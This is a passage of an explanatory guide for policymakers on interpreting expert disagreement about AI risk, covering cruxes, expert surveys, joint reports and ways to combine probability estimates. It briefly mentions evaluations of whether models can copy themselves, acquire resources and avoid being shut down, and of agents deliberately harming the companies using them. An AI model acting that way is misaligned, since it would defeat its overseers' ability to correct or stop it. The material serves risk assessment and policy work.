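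That is about as good as the cruxes in the study. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for each participant's own best question, the median reduction in uncertainty was 9.5% among sceptics and 5.3% among concerned participants.

#### The question that would close the gap most

The answer to a crux between two people should also bring their estimates closer together. The best crux Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

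One pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how little even this would achieve:

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into 22%. Using that probability to weight the gap if the finding occurs and the gap if it doesn't gives an average of about 21.7 points, one point less than the present gap. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the reduction is about 5%.

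For this pair, the gap narrows only if METR doesn't find the abilities. If METR did find them, the median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave that finding only a 1% chance. Several concerned participants said the finding might reassure them, because it would show that the tests work and could prompt governments to act.

By late 2026, METR had much better access to the evidence than when the participants made their forecasts. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test models they were using internally, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. But that report is about agents that might deliberately harm the company using them, while the crux is about models surviving on their own outside the company. The incident in the UK safety evaluation is also relevant, but it isn't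 enough on its own because the crux requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. A committee that wants to use this crux should ask METR about each ability separately rather than wait until 2030 for a single verdict.

#### Questions that changed few minds

Some questions that often come up in debates about AI turned out to be poor cruxes. It made no difference to the median member of either group whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems. Growth of over 15% in the world economy in a single year by 2070 would have made ten participants more worried and eight less worried. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful and dangerous AI had become.

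Each group would also learn a lot if people on its own side changed their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers said by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Christiano is one of the five, and his November 2026 warning doesn't suggest that his estimate has halved. Officials can expect such a warning to worry people who already trust Christiano and to have little effect on those who don't.

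### Can language models find the cruxes?

Two studies in 2026 give a committee's staff reason to be cautious about asking a chatbot what two experts really disagree about. The studies tested related abilities, and the results were discouraging.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a crux that should have an answer within a particular 30-day period. Dai and colleagues then measured how far the betting odds on the main question moved when the answer to the crux came out.

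The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random, with a top score of 0.016 bits against the baseline's 0.007. The weaker models' scores were not statistically distinguishable from the baseline. More capable models did better, so models released since the test may well score higher. The test may also slightly underrate good cruxes, because odds hardly move when bettors have already guessed the answer.

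In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict why their own forecasts disagreed. They had models make many separate forecasts of the same event, compared the forecasts in pairs, and recorded the factual questions on which each pair differed. The events were 15 from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59 college basketball games.

When Reber and colleagues asked models to name these questions in advance, the answers matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have. Before one basketball game, for example, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but the forecasts disagreed about matters such as how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball. Models did better after reading a single forecast, but still missed many of the cruxes. For the Metaculus events, the models had to name the cruxes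 without the web searches that informed the forecasts, but for the basketball games they had the same scouting reports that were used for the forecasts, so missing information can't explain the failure there.

Staff who use a language model should therefore give it the testimony of both experts instead of asking it to guess where they differ. They should also ask several times and compare the answers. The podcast study suggests that models are fairly good at laying out an argument someone has already made, but the experts should still check the result.

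### Questions to put to both sides

A committee can ask the experts directly, preferably in writing and before they hear each other's answers:

1. Could you and the other witness both be right?
2. What do you mean by the most important word in your claim, such as "control", "catastrophe" or "relationship"?
3. What could happen in the next two years that would most change your estimate of this risk?
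4. How likely is that event, and what would your estimate be if it happened and if it didn't?
5. Do you expect the same event to change the other witness's mind, and in which direction?
6. If you agreed about everything that is likely to happen, would you still want different laws?

The committee can use the numbers in the answers to the third and fourth questions to check whether an expert is consistent. It can also use these answers to write down a date and a test before anyone knows the result, so neither side can later claim to have expected it all along. If the two experts would interpret the same event in opposite ways, the committee should find out why before spending money to watch for it.

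The sixth question shows how much of the disagreement is about values, and may also show that the committee doesn't have to settle the rest. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both forecasts "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'."

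## Reading surveys and joint reports of experts

A committee can keep questioning two witnesses until it understands why they disagree, but it can't question the hundreds of experts behind a survey or a joint report. It has to work out from the document how the organisers chose the experts, what they asked and how they summarised the answers. Officials who deal with AI risk are likely to see three such documents from 2026: a survey of 272 experts, a set of forecasts from a standing panel, and a report that researchers wrote for governments. An advocate could accurately quote a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from the survey, while an opponent could also accurately quote 1% from the panel.

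### A survey in three rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read the other participants' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most famous. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

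The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity assuming no new measures.

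| Risk | Experts in the field | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
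| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information that AI systems spread by mistake | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

The order within this table means almost nothing, because only 0.05 points separate the top risk from the fifth and the ranges in brackets overlap. Those ranges show how precisely the survey measured the average answer, not the wide spread of individual answers. Most experts expected harm around the middle of the scale, but they disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe.

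The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, that combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same events would cause all of them, it could be close to 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer a high one. Some of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

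### Why the ratings don't settle priorities

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the figures for any two risks come from different, overlapping groups. As many as 163 experts rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm. If specialists tend to see their own subject as more dangerous than other people do, all the figures are too high, and those from the most worried specialists are the most inflated. Nobody can correct for this afterwards, because no group rated every risk.

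Recruitment may also have raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from a database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 took part. The other 109 presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. All participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. But people who think AI risk is overblown have little reason to volunteer for three rounds of questions about it, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more worried than most.

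The harm scale also treats a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equally severe. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, an interactive chart of the results, experts had to use the highest severity level when several types of harm were possible. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic, so an official can't tell whether the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks mostly reflects fear of mass death or of costly cyberattacks. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

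The study by Saeri and colleagues estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, but the last column of the table gives only a hint of where action would avert the most harm. The experts estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, compared with about two fifths for dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these measures short, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a licensing law. The experts may also have assumed that work on some risks was already under way. The study did not ask them which measures would work or what they would cost.

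They nevertheless conclude that the results call for urgent action, because a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. The guidelines they cite come from two American agencies that manage dams. Eighteen risks fail that standard, so an official who accepts it still has to choose among them.

#### Severity and concern

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. This question avoids the problem of different groups rating different risks. The leading choices were:

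- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralisation (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%)
- loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% of the experts would have chosen each risk. The leading risk, cyberattacks and weapons, got only about twice that. An advocate who says that experts consider it the greatest AI danger overstates the result, because nearly three quarters of them left it out of their top three.

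The two rankings also differ, with overreliance on AI eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth in severity. Experts may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their own fields, or they may care about harms that the severity scale measures badly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. A risk that ranks high on both lists, as power centralisation does, has a somewhat stronger claim to attention than one that ranks high on only one.

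The experts also rated who should deal with each risk, and mostly named governments and developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. Legislators can weigh those ratings as opinions and need not defer to them.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

A reader commenting on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the Delphi study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause of harm instead of only AI. If they hardly changed, AI might not have added much danger, and people might be associating it with dangers that already existed.

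The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides a partial answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, set up the panel to survey experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI over several years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the main results of the panel's ninth survey, Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

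The panel's definition of a global catastrophe is much stricter than the Delphi study's. It requires that more than a tenth of the world's population die within five years, which today means over 800 million people. The institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe in two futures: a slow one, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

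| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's headline is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. Each figure assumes a particular future, so none is a forecast. An official who gave rapid progress a 40% chance and slow progress 60%, ignoring anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. Someone who accepted the same figures but gave the two scenarios different probabilities could reach a very different total.

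Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The median share of the total risk that individual experts attributed to AI was about two thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. These shares suggest that experts think AI adds danger, but they don't fully answer the reader's question, because some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

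#### A smaller disaster

Wave 9 respondents also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters, and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

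Superforecasters were more confident than experts that such an event would happen, although they have generally been less worried than experts about human extinction. The two views are compatible because an event that kills 50 people, fewer than die in many plane crashes, is far smaller than extinction. An official who hears that superforecasters are "sceptical about AI risk" should ask which risk the claim refers to.

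Exact definitions can also exclude events that people care about. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

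#### How much the definitions explain

The advocate's 21% and the opponent's 1% are answers to different questions, so they don't by themselves show that experts disagree. The panel's smaller disaster helps show how much this matters, because it has the same $100 billion threshold as the Delphi study. Experts on the panel thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had a 25% chance of happening by 2031. That implies a probability of roughly 62% × 25% = 15.5% that it will happen by then.

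| | Delphi study | Panel, global catastrophe | Panel, smaller disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to rights or democracy | Over 10% of people die within five years | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Deadline | September 2030 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Assumption | No new measures | Slow or rapid progress | None |
| Probability | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities | 0.08% or 1% | About 15.5% |

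Changing the definition raises the same panel's figure from at most 1% to about 15.5%, though the deadline also changes slightly. Different definitions could therefore explain most of the gap between the two studies. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about earlier tournaments, whose forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 were for 800 million deaths.

This doesn't prove that the two groups agree. The panel's probability for its smaller disaster is lower than the Delphi figure for a single risk, but it should be higher, because that disaster requires far fewer deaths and can come from any use of AI. However, the Delphi experts could count harms to democracy and privacy that the panel's question leaves out. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the panel's are medians. Only a survey that asked both groups the same question could show how much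 they actually disagree.

The panel is less useful for ranking risks. Wave 9 covered cybercrime and democratic decline as well as catastrophes, but measured them in different units. For example, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. The institute didn't ask anyone to compare those losses with a country losing its democracy.

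### A question that its own authors misreported

The table of slow and rapid futures is most useful to someone who knows how likely experts think rapid progress is. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), seemed to give this probability. It originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario.

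The institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the answer is a forecast of a vote. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has only a 5% chance but expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens. Another thinks it has a 30% chance and expects the whole panel to recognise whether it has happened. The best answer for both is 30%, although the second expert considers rapid progress six times as likely as the first does.

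The institute's wording was sensible because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. After the criticism, it corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose "rapid". The correction can't fully fix the result, because at least one superforecaster on the panel had misread the question, and others probably did too. The institute replied that its main findings rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agrees that the mistake doesn't discredit the rest of the report. The proposed remedy is to ask for the probability directly and add a second question that the institute can score.

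Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the choice of scenarios in the same question. Respondents could choose only slow, moderate or rapid progress, and Bouchard thought even the slow scenario was too optimistic, partly because it included household robots that can load a dishwasher. Progress since 2025 has weakened this objection for mental work, though less obviously for housework. Officials should still check whether a survey let respondents say they expected less than its lowest scenario.

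Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A larger panel would measure the average opinion more precisely, but its members would be just as unsure.

### A report written for governments

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February, summarises existing research instead of polling experts. Governments commissioned the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. A team of more than 30 people writes the reports under Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the series and has final responsibility.

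Governments take part mainly through an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one person, according to Bengio and colleagues. These nominees comment on drafts, as do civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The report carries a disclaimer that its text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government, so an advocate who claims that thirty countries endorse a finding is overstating their support. The report is still harder than most documents to dismiss as the work of one camp, because its senior advisers include both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement.

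The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects to avoid duplicating other assessments. Someone who reads only the new edition could easily conclude that experts no longer worry about bias. The writers don't rank the risks they do cover or make policy recommendations.

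The International AI Safety Report describes expert disagreement in words instead of percentages. It states that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe. It doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view, so a reader can't tell an even split from a small group of dissenters. But it does trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. A committee can ask its witnesses about each of these separately.

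The section on jobs has more data behind it than the discussion of loss of control, where the evidence comes mostly from laboratory tests and theory. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment, while several others found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Economists disagree about what comes next, partly because they differ on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. The phrase "experts disagree" can therefore describe topics with very different amounts of evidence.

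Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though those abilities were improving. By late 2026, an official should treat this as a description of older models and check it against later evidence, such as the incident in the UK safety evaluation.

### A proposal to build consensus

Summarising research doesn't make researchers agree. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, work to build that agreement. Bommasani, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, thinks the report should stick to gathering evidence.

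The model for joint expert reports is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate climate experts, and a bureau selects authors from them for expertise and for balance between regions and disciplines. The authors try to reach agreement by discussion rather than by vote. Where they can't, they describe the uncertainty with standard terms tied to ranges of probability, and may set out competing interpretations. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

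Bommasani suggests starting with a permanent working group, a special category of papers, and debates accompanied by surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The first topics would be technical, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how a law should define the models it covers.

Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and that these topics depend on scientific expertise. Others will say that AI researchers disagree too deeply. Bommasani answers that climate scientists once did too, and that opponents can at least agree on how to measure something. This answer is persuasive for the technical topics but less so for loss of control, because much of that dispute is about systems nobody has built yet.

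NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and people from the industry help run it. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this the way it handles conflicts of interest when reviewing papers. But those rules mainly keep individuals from judging work in which they have a stake, and they would do little about an interest that much of the membership shares.

For someone setting priorities, the most serious problem with joint reports is that groups seeking consensus tend to concentrate on expected outcomes they can quantify and play down extreme ones. Bommasani takes this point from critics of the IPCC. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. An official might receive a firm joint statement on how to test chatbots and nothing on loss of control, and could easily mistake the omission for a sign that the risk is low.

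The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI, which also draws on the IPCC's example. In 2025, Bommasani thought the panel's exact function was still unclear.

### Checklist for the next survey or report

1. What exactly counts as the harm, and by what date?
2. What did the organisers tell people to assume about AI progress or new laws?
3. Who chose the experts, how many declined, and did they all judge the same risks?
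4. Is the main figure a mean or a median, and how widely did individual answers vary?
5. Does the summary match the original wording of the question?
6. Which risks did the organisers leave out, and why?
7. Did anyone ask how much each risk could be reduced, and at what cost?
8. When did the experts answer, or when did the writers stop collecting evidence?

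## Combining probability estimates that are far apart

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, millions of people learned that AI researchers estimate the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed this alongside Hinton's 10% to 20% and Amodei's 25%, although Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab. A legislator is more likely to take the number literally, as they would a one-in-ten chance that a plane will crash.

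Even people who answer the same question can give very different probabilities. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median initial estimate was 25% among concerned participants and 0.1% among sceptics. An official who wants a single probability has to decide whether such estimates deserve any weight, and then how to combine them.

### Whether to use the numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these numbers to make policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), they look for a way to justify a particular estimate to a sceptic and do not find one.

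An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of anything like extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither comparison helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit the Earth because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. There is no such theory for technical progress and government decisions.

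Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Nobody would notice from the scores if that forecaster habitually rated one-in-a-million dangers at 1%, because an official would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of telling the two apart.

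This argument works better against small numbers than large ones. If a forecaster gave each of twenty unrelated dangers a 25% chance, the chance that none of them would happen would be only 0.3%, so an exaggeration that large would soon be found out. A 25% chance of extinction from AI is harder to check because there aren't twenty similar cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect risk estimates to be exaggerated. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rules out an event that then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons for underestimation, but leave them out because they think the burden of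 proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a political view, and an official may reasonably disagree with it.

#### The case for acting on uncertain numbers

The law professor Matthew Tokson replied that September in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), which points out that governments already regulate risks they can't calculate precisely, such as climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. When a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

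Tokson also thinks forecasters can break extinction into steps that have precedents, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. For example, AI already exceeds people at games such as chess, existing systems have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and more capable species have wiped out less capable ones. Breaking the question up shows where two experts differ, but it doesn't necessarily bring their totals closer. If one expert gives each of three steps a 20% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and the other gives each step 80%, their totals are 0.8% and 51%.

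Maximin requires probabilities too, because an official needs at least a rough estimate to judge whether a risk is "nontrivial". It also gives no clear answer if both policies could end in catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely.

Tokson relies heavily on a survey in which most AI experts reportedly gave extinction or something equally bad at least a 10% chance. Other groups have given lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

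Narayanan and Kapoor's position has a similar weakness. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be so confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader suggested that policies should also do some good if the risk is high, which seems a fair addition.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that no one can justify an estimate of 10% over one of 5%. But an official who refuses to use a probability will still act as if there were one. Suppose a measure costs $50 million and would avert $1 billion of harm if a catastrophe is coming. It is worth its cost if the chance of that catastrophe is above 5%, so approving or rejecting it implies a judgment about whether the chance is that high. The official can make that judgment without an exact estimate.

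### How the averaging method decides the answer

The obvious way to combine 25% and 0.1% is to take their simple average, about 12.6%. At that probability the measure is worth $126 million, well above its cost.

Many forecasters would take the geometric mean of the odds instead. Odds of 25% are 1 to 3, and odds of 0.1% are 1 to 999. Their product is 1 to 2,997, and its square root is 1 to about 55, or 1.8%. At that probability the measure is worth $18 million, so the official should reject it. The change of method has reversed the decision, using the same two expert estimates.

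*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, defends the simple average by supposing that one expert has taken everything into account, the other adds nothing useful, and the official doesn't know which is which. The estimates of 25% and 0.1% are then equally likely to be right, so the correct figure is their average, 12.6%. The simple average also stays consistent across several outcomes. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The simple average gives every outcome a third, while the geometric mean of the odds gives each about 32.5%, which adds up to only about 97%.

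The geometric mean is more defensible when the experts are judging largely the same evidence but some have seen more of it. Those who have seen more tend to give more extreme figures, and the geometric mean gives extreme figures more weight. In one commenter's simulation of such a case, posted in reply to the post, it did better across a wide range of settings. The commenter also says that it consistently beats the simple average on single yes-or-no questions at Metaculus.

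The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both experts see a test result that triples the odds of catastrophe. With the geometric mean, the official gets 5.2% whether the update is applied before or after combining the estimates. With the simple average, the official gets 25% if the update is applied before and 30% if it is applied after.

Each method can go badly wrong. Another commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The simple average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean is about one in 20 million. But a single recklessly low estimate can distort the geometric mean just as badly. If the sceptic had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the simple average would still be 12.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to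 0.06%. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other expert knew.

Sometimes the right answer isn't between the two estimates at all. If the experts have separate evidence, the official should combine the evidence, and that depends on what everyone believed beforehand:

combined odds = odds from expert A × odds from expert B ÷ starting odds

Suppose two experts both estimate 25%. If both started at 50%, each found evidence that lowered their estimate, and combining that evidence gives 10%. If both started at 10%, each found evidence that raised their estimate, and combining that evidence gives 50%. The table applies all three methods to the original pair of estimates.

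| Method | Result for 25% and 0.1% | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 12.6% | One expert is right, and nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.8% | Both judge roughly the same evidence |
| Combining evidence, starting at 50% | 0.03% | Each has separate evidence |
| Combining evidence, starting at 10% | 0.3% | Each has separate evidence |
| Combining evidence, starting at 1% | 3.2% | Each has separate evidence |

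AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so the last three rows are hard to justify. The choice between the first two is closer. Shared evidence favours the geometric mean, but the two groups in the collaboration disagreed largely because they had different views of how the world works. Treating those views as rival theories, one of which may be right, favours the simple average. For a decision about money, the simple average is probably the safer default, because it doesn't let one confident sceptic cancel a warning. It should exclude estimates from people who know nothing about the subject.

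Before averaging the experts' estimates, an official should work out what decision each one would lead to. If the measure cost $500,000, it would be worthwhile even at a probability of 0.1%, so the official would not need to choose an averaging method.

### Why the most alarming estimate is usually too high

Averaging combines several estimates of one risk. An official who compares estimates of several risks and picks the largest faces a different problem, even if every estimate is honest.

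Suppose ten AI risks are equally serious, an analyst estimates each one with some random error, and an official picks the risk that looks worst. Because the risks are equal, that one looks worst only because its estimate has the largest error in the alarming direction. On average, it will look about 1.5 standard deviations too serious, where a standard deviation measures the typical size of an error. Economists call this the optimizer's curse. An official who compares more risks should expect the worst-looking one to be more exaggerated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the average excess as 0.85 standard deviations for three options and about 2 for thirty.

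The problem shrinks when the risks really differ, because the risk with the highest estimate is then more often the worst one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that it shrinks more slowly than the original paper stated. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, and the chance of picking the right option is 73%.

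#### Pulling a claim back towards what was likely

The remedy is the updating rule that Vivalt and Coville's policymakers failed to follow when they ignored margins of error. The official moves from the estimate they held before hearing the claim only part of the way towards it, by this fraction:

weight = 1 / (1 + noise variance ÷ prior variance)

Here the prior variance measures how much risks of this kind actually differ, and the noise variance measures how far claims about them tend to be from the truth.

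Suppose an official expects an AI risk to cause $2 billion of harm a year, with a prior variance of 1. An advocate claims $8 billion, and the claim's noise variance is 4. The weight on the claim is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 2 + 0.2 × (8 − 2) = $3.2 billion.

If the official also knows that this advocate tends to overstate by $1 billion, the official should first lower the claim to $7 billion. The corrected estimate is then 2 + 0.2 × 5 = $3.0 billion. Removing the slant makes little difference here because the claim gets only a fifth of the weight. It would matter more if the claim were more precise. With a noise variance of 0.25, the weight would be 0.8, and removing the slant would lower the estimate from $6.8 billion to $6.0 billion. Officials can therefore spend less time working out an advocate's exact slant when the evidence is poor.

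The correction can change which risk comes first. Suppose a second advocate claims $5 billion for another risk but has good data with a noise variance of 0.25. The corrected estimate is 2 + 0.8 × 3 = $4.4 billion, which puts this risk ahead of the one with the $8 billion claim.

titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, shows how strong this effect can be. In a simulation of thirty charities, half had well-studied programmes and half had speculative ones whose estimates contained errors four times as large. The two halves were equally good on average. Someone who simply picked the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Picking the best-looking well-studied charity saved nearly twice as many lives. After the correction, a speculative charity needed an estimate four times as high to compete.

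The weight depends on the ratio of the two variances, so this correction doesn't necessarily favor putting present harms ahead of catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks that AI risks range from a nuisance to extinction has a very large prior variance, and should discount an alarming claim much less. In the earlier example, a prior variance of 16 instead of 1 would raise the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 and the corrected estimate from $3.2 billion to $6.8 billion. Two officials could agree about how poor the evidence is and still disagree about how much to discount the claim, because their prior variances differ.

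Nobody can measure either variance for AI catastrophes. titotal warns that errors may also be correlated, which weakens the curse, or occasionally enormous, which strengthens it. titotal also warns that a badly chosen correction could do more harm than good. The charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, but it discounts weak evidence case by case. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. A committee could similarly agree on a rough discount for each kind of evidence before it hears any claims.

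### Separating evidence from ignorance

A corrected probability still doesn't show whether an expert has strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes two measures that show this. "P(doom)" is researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

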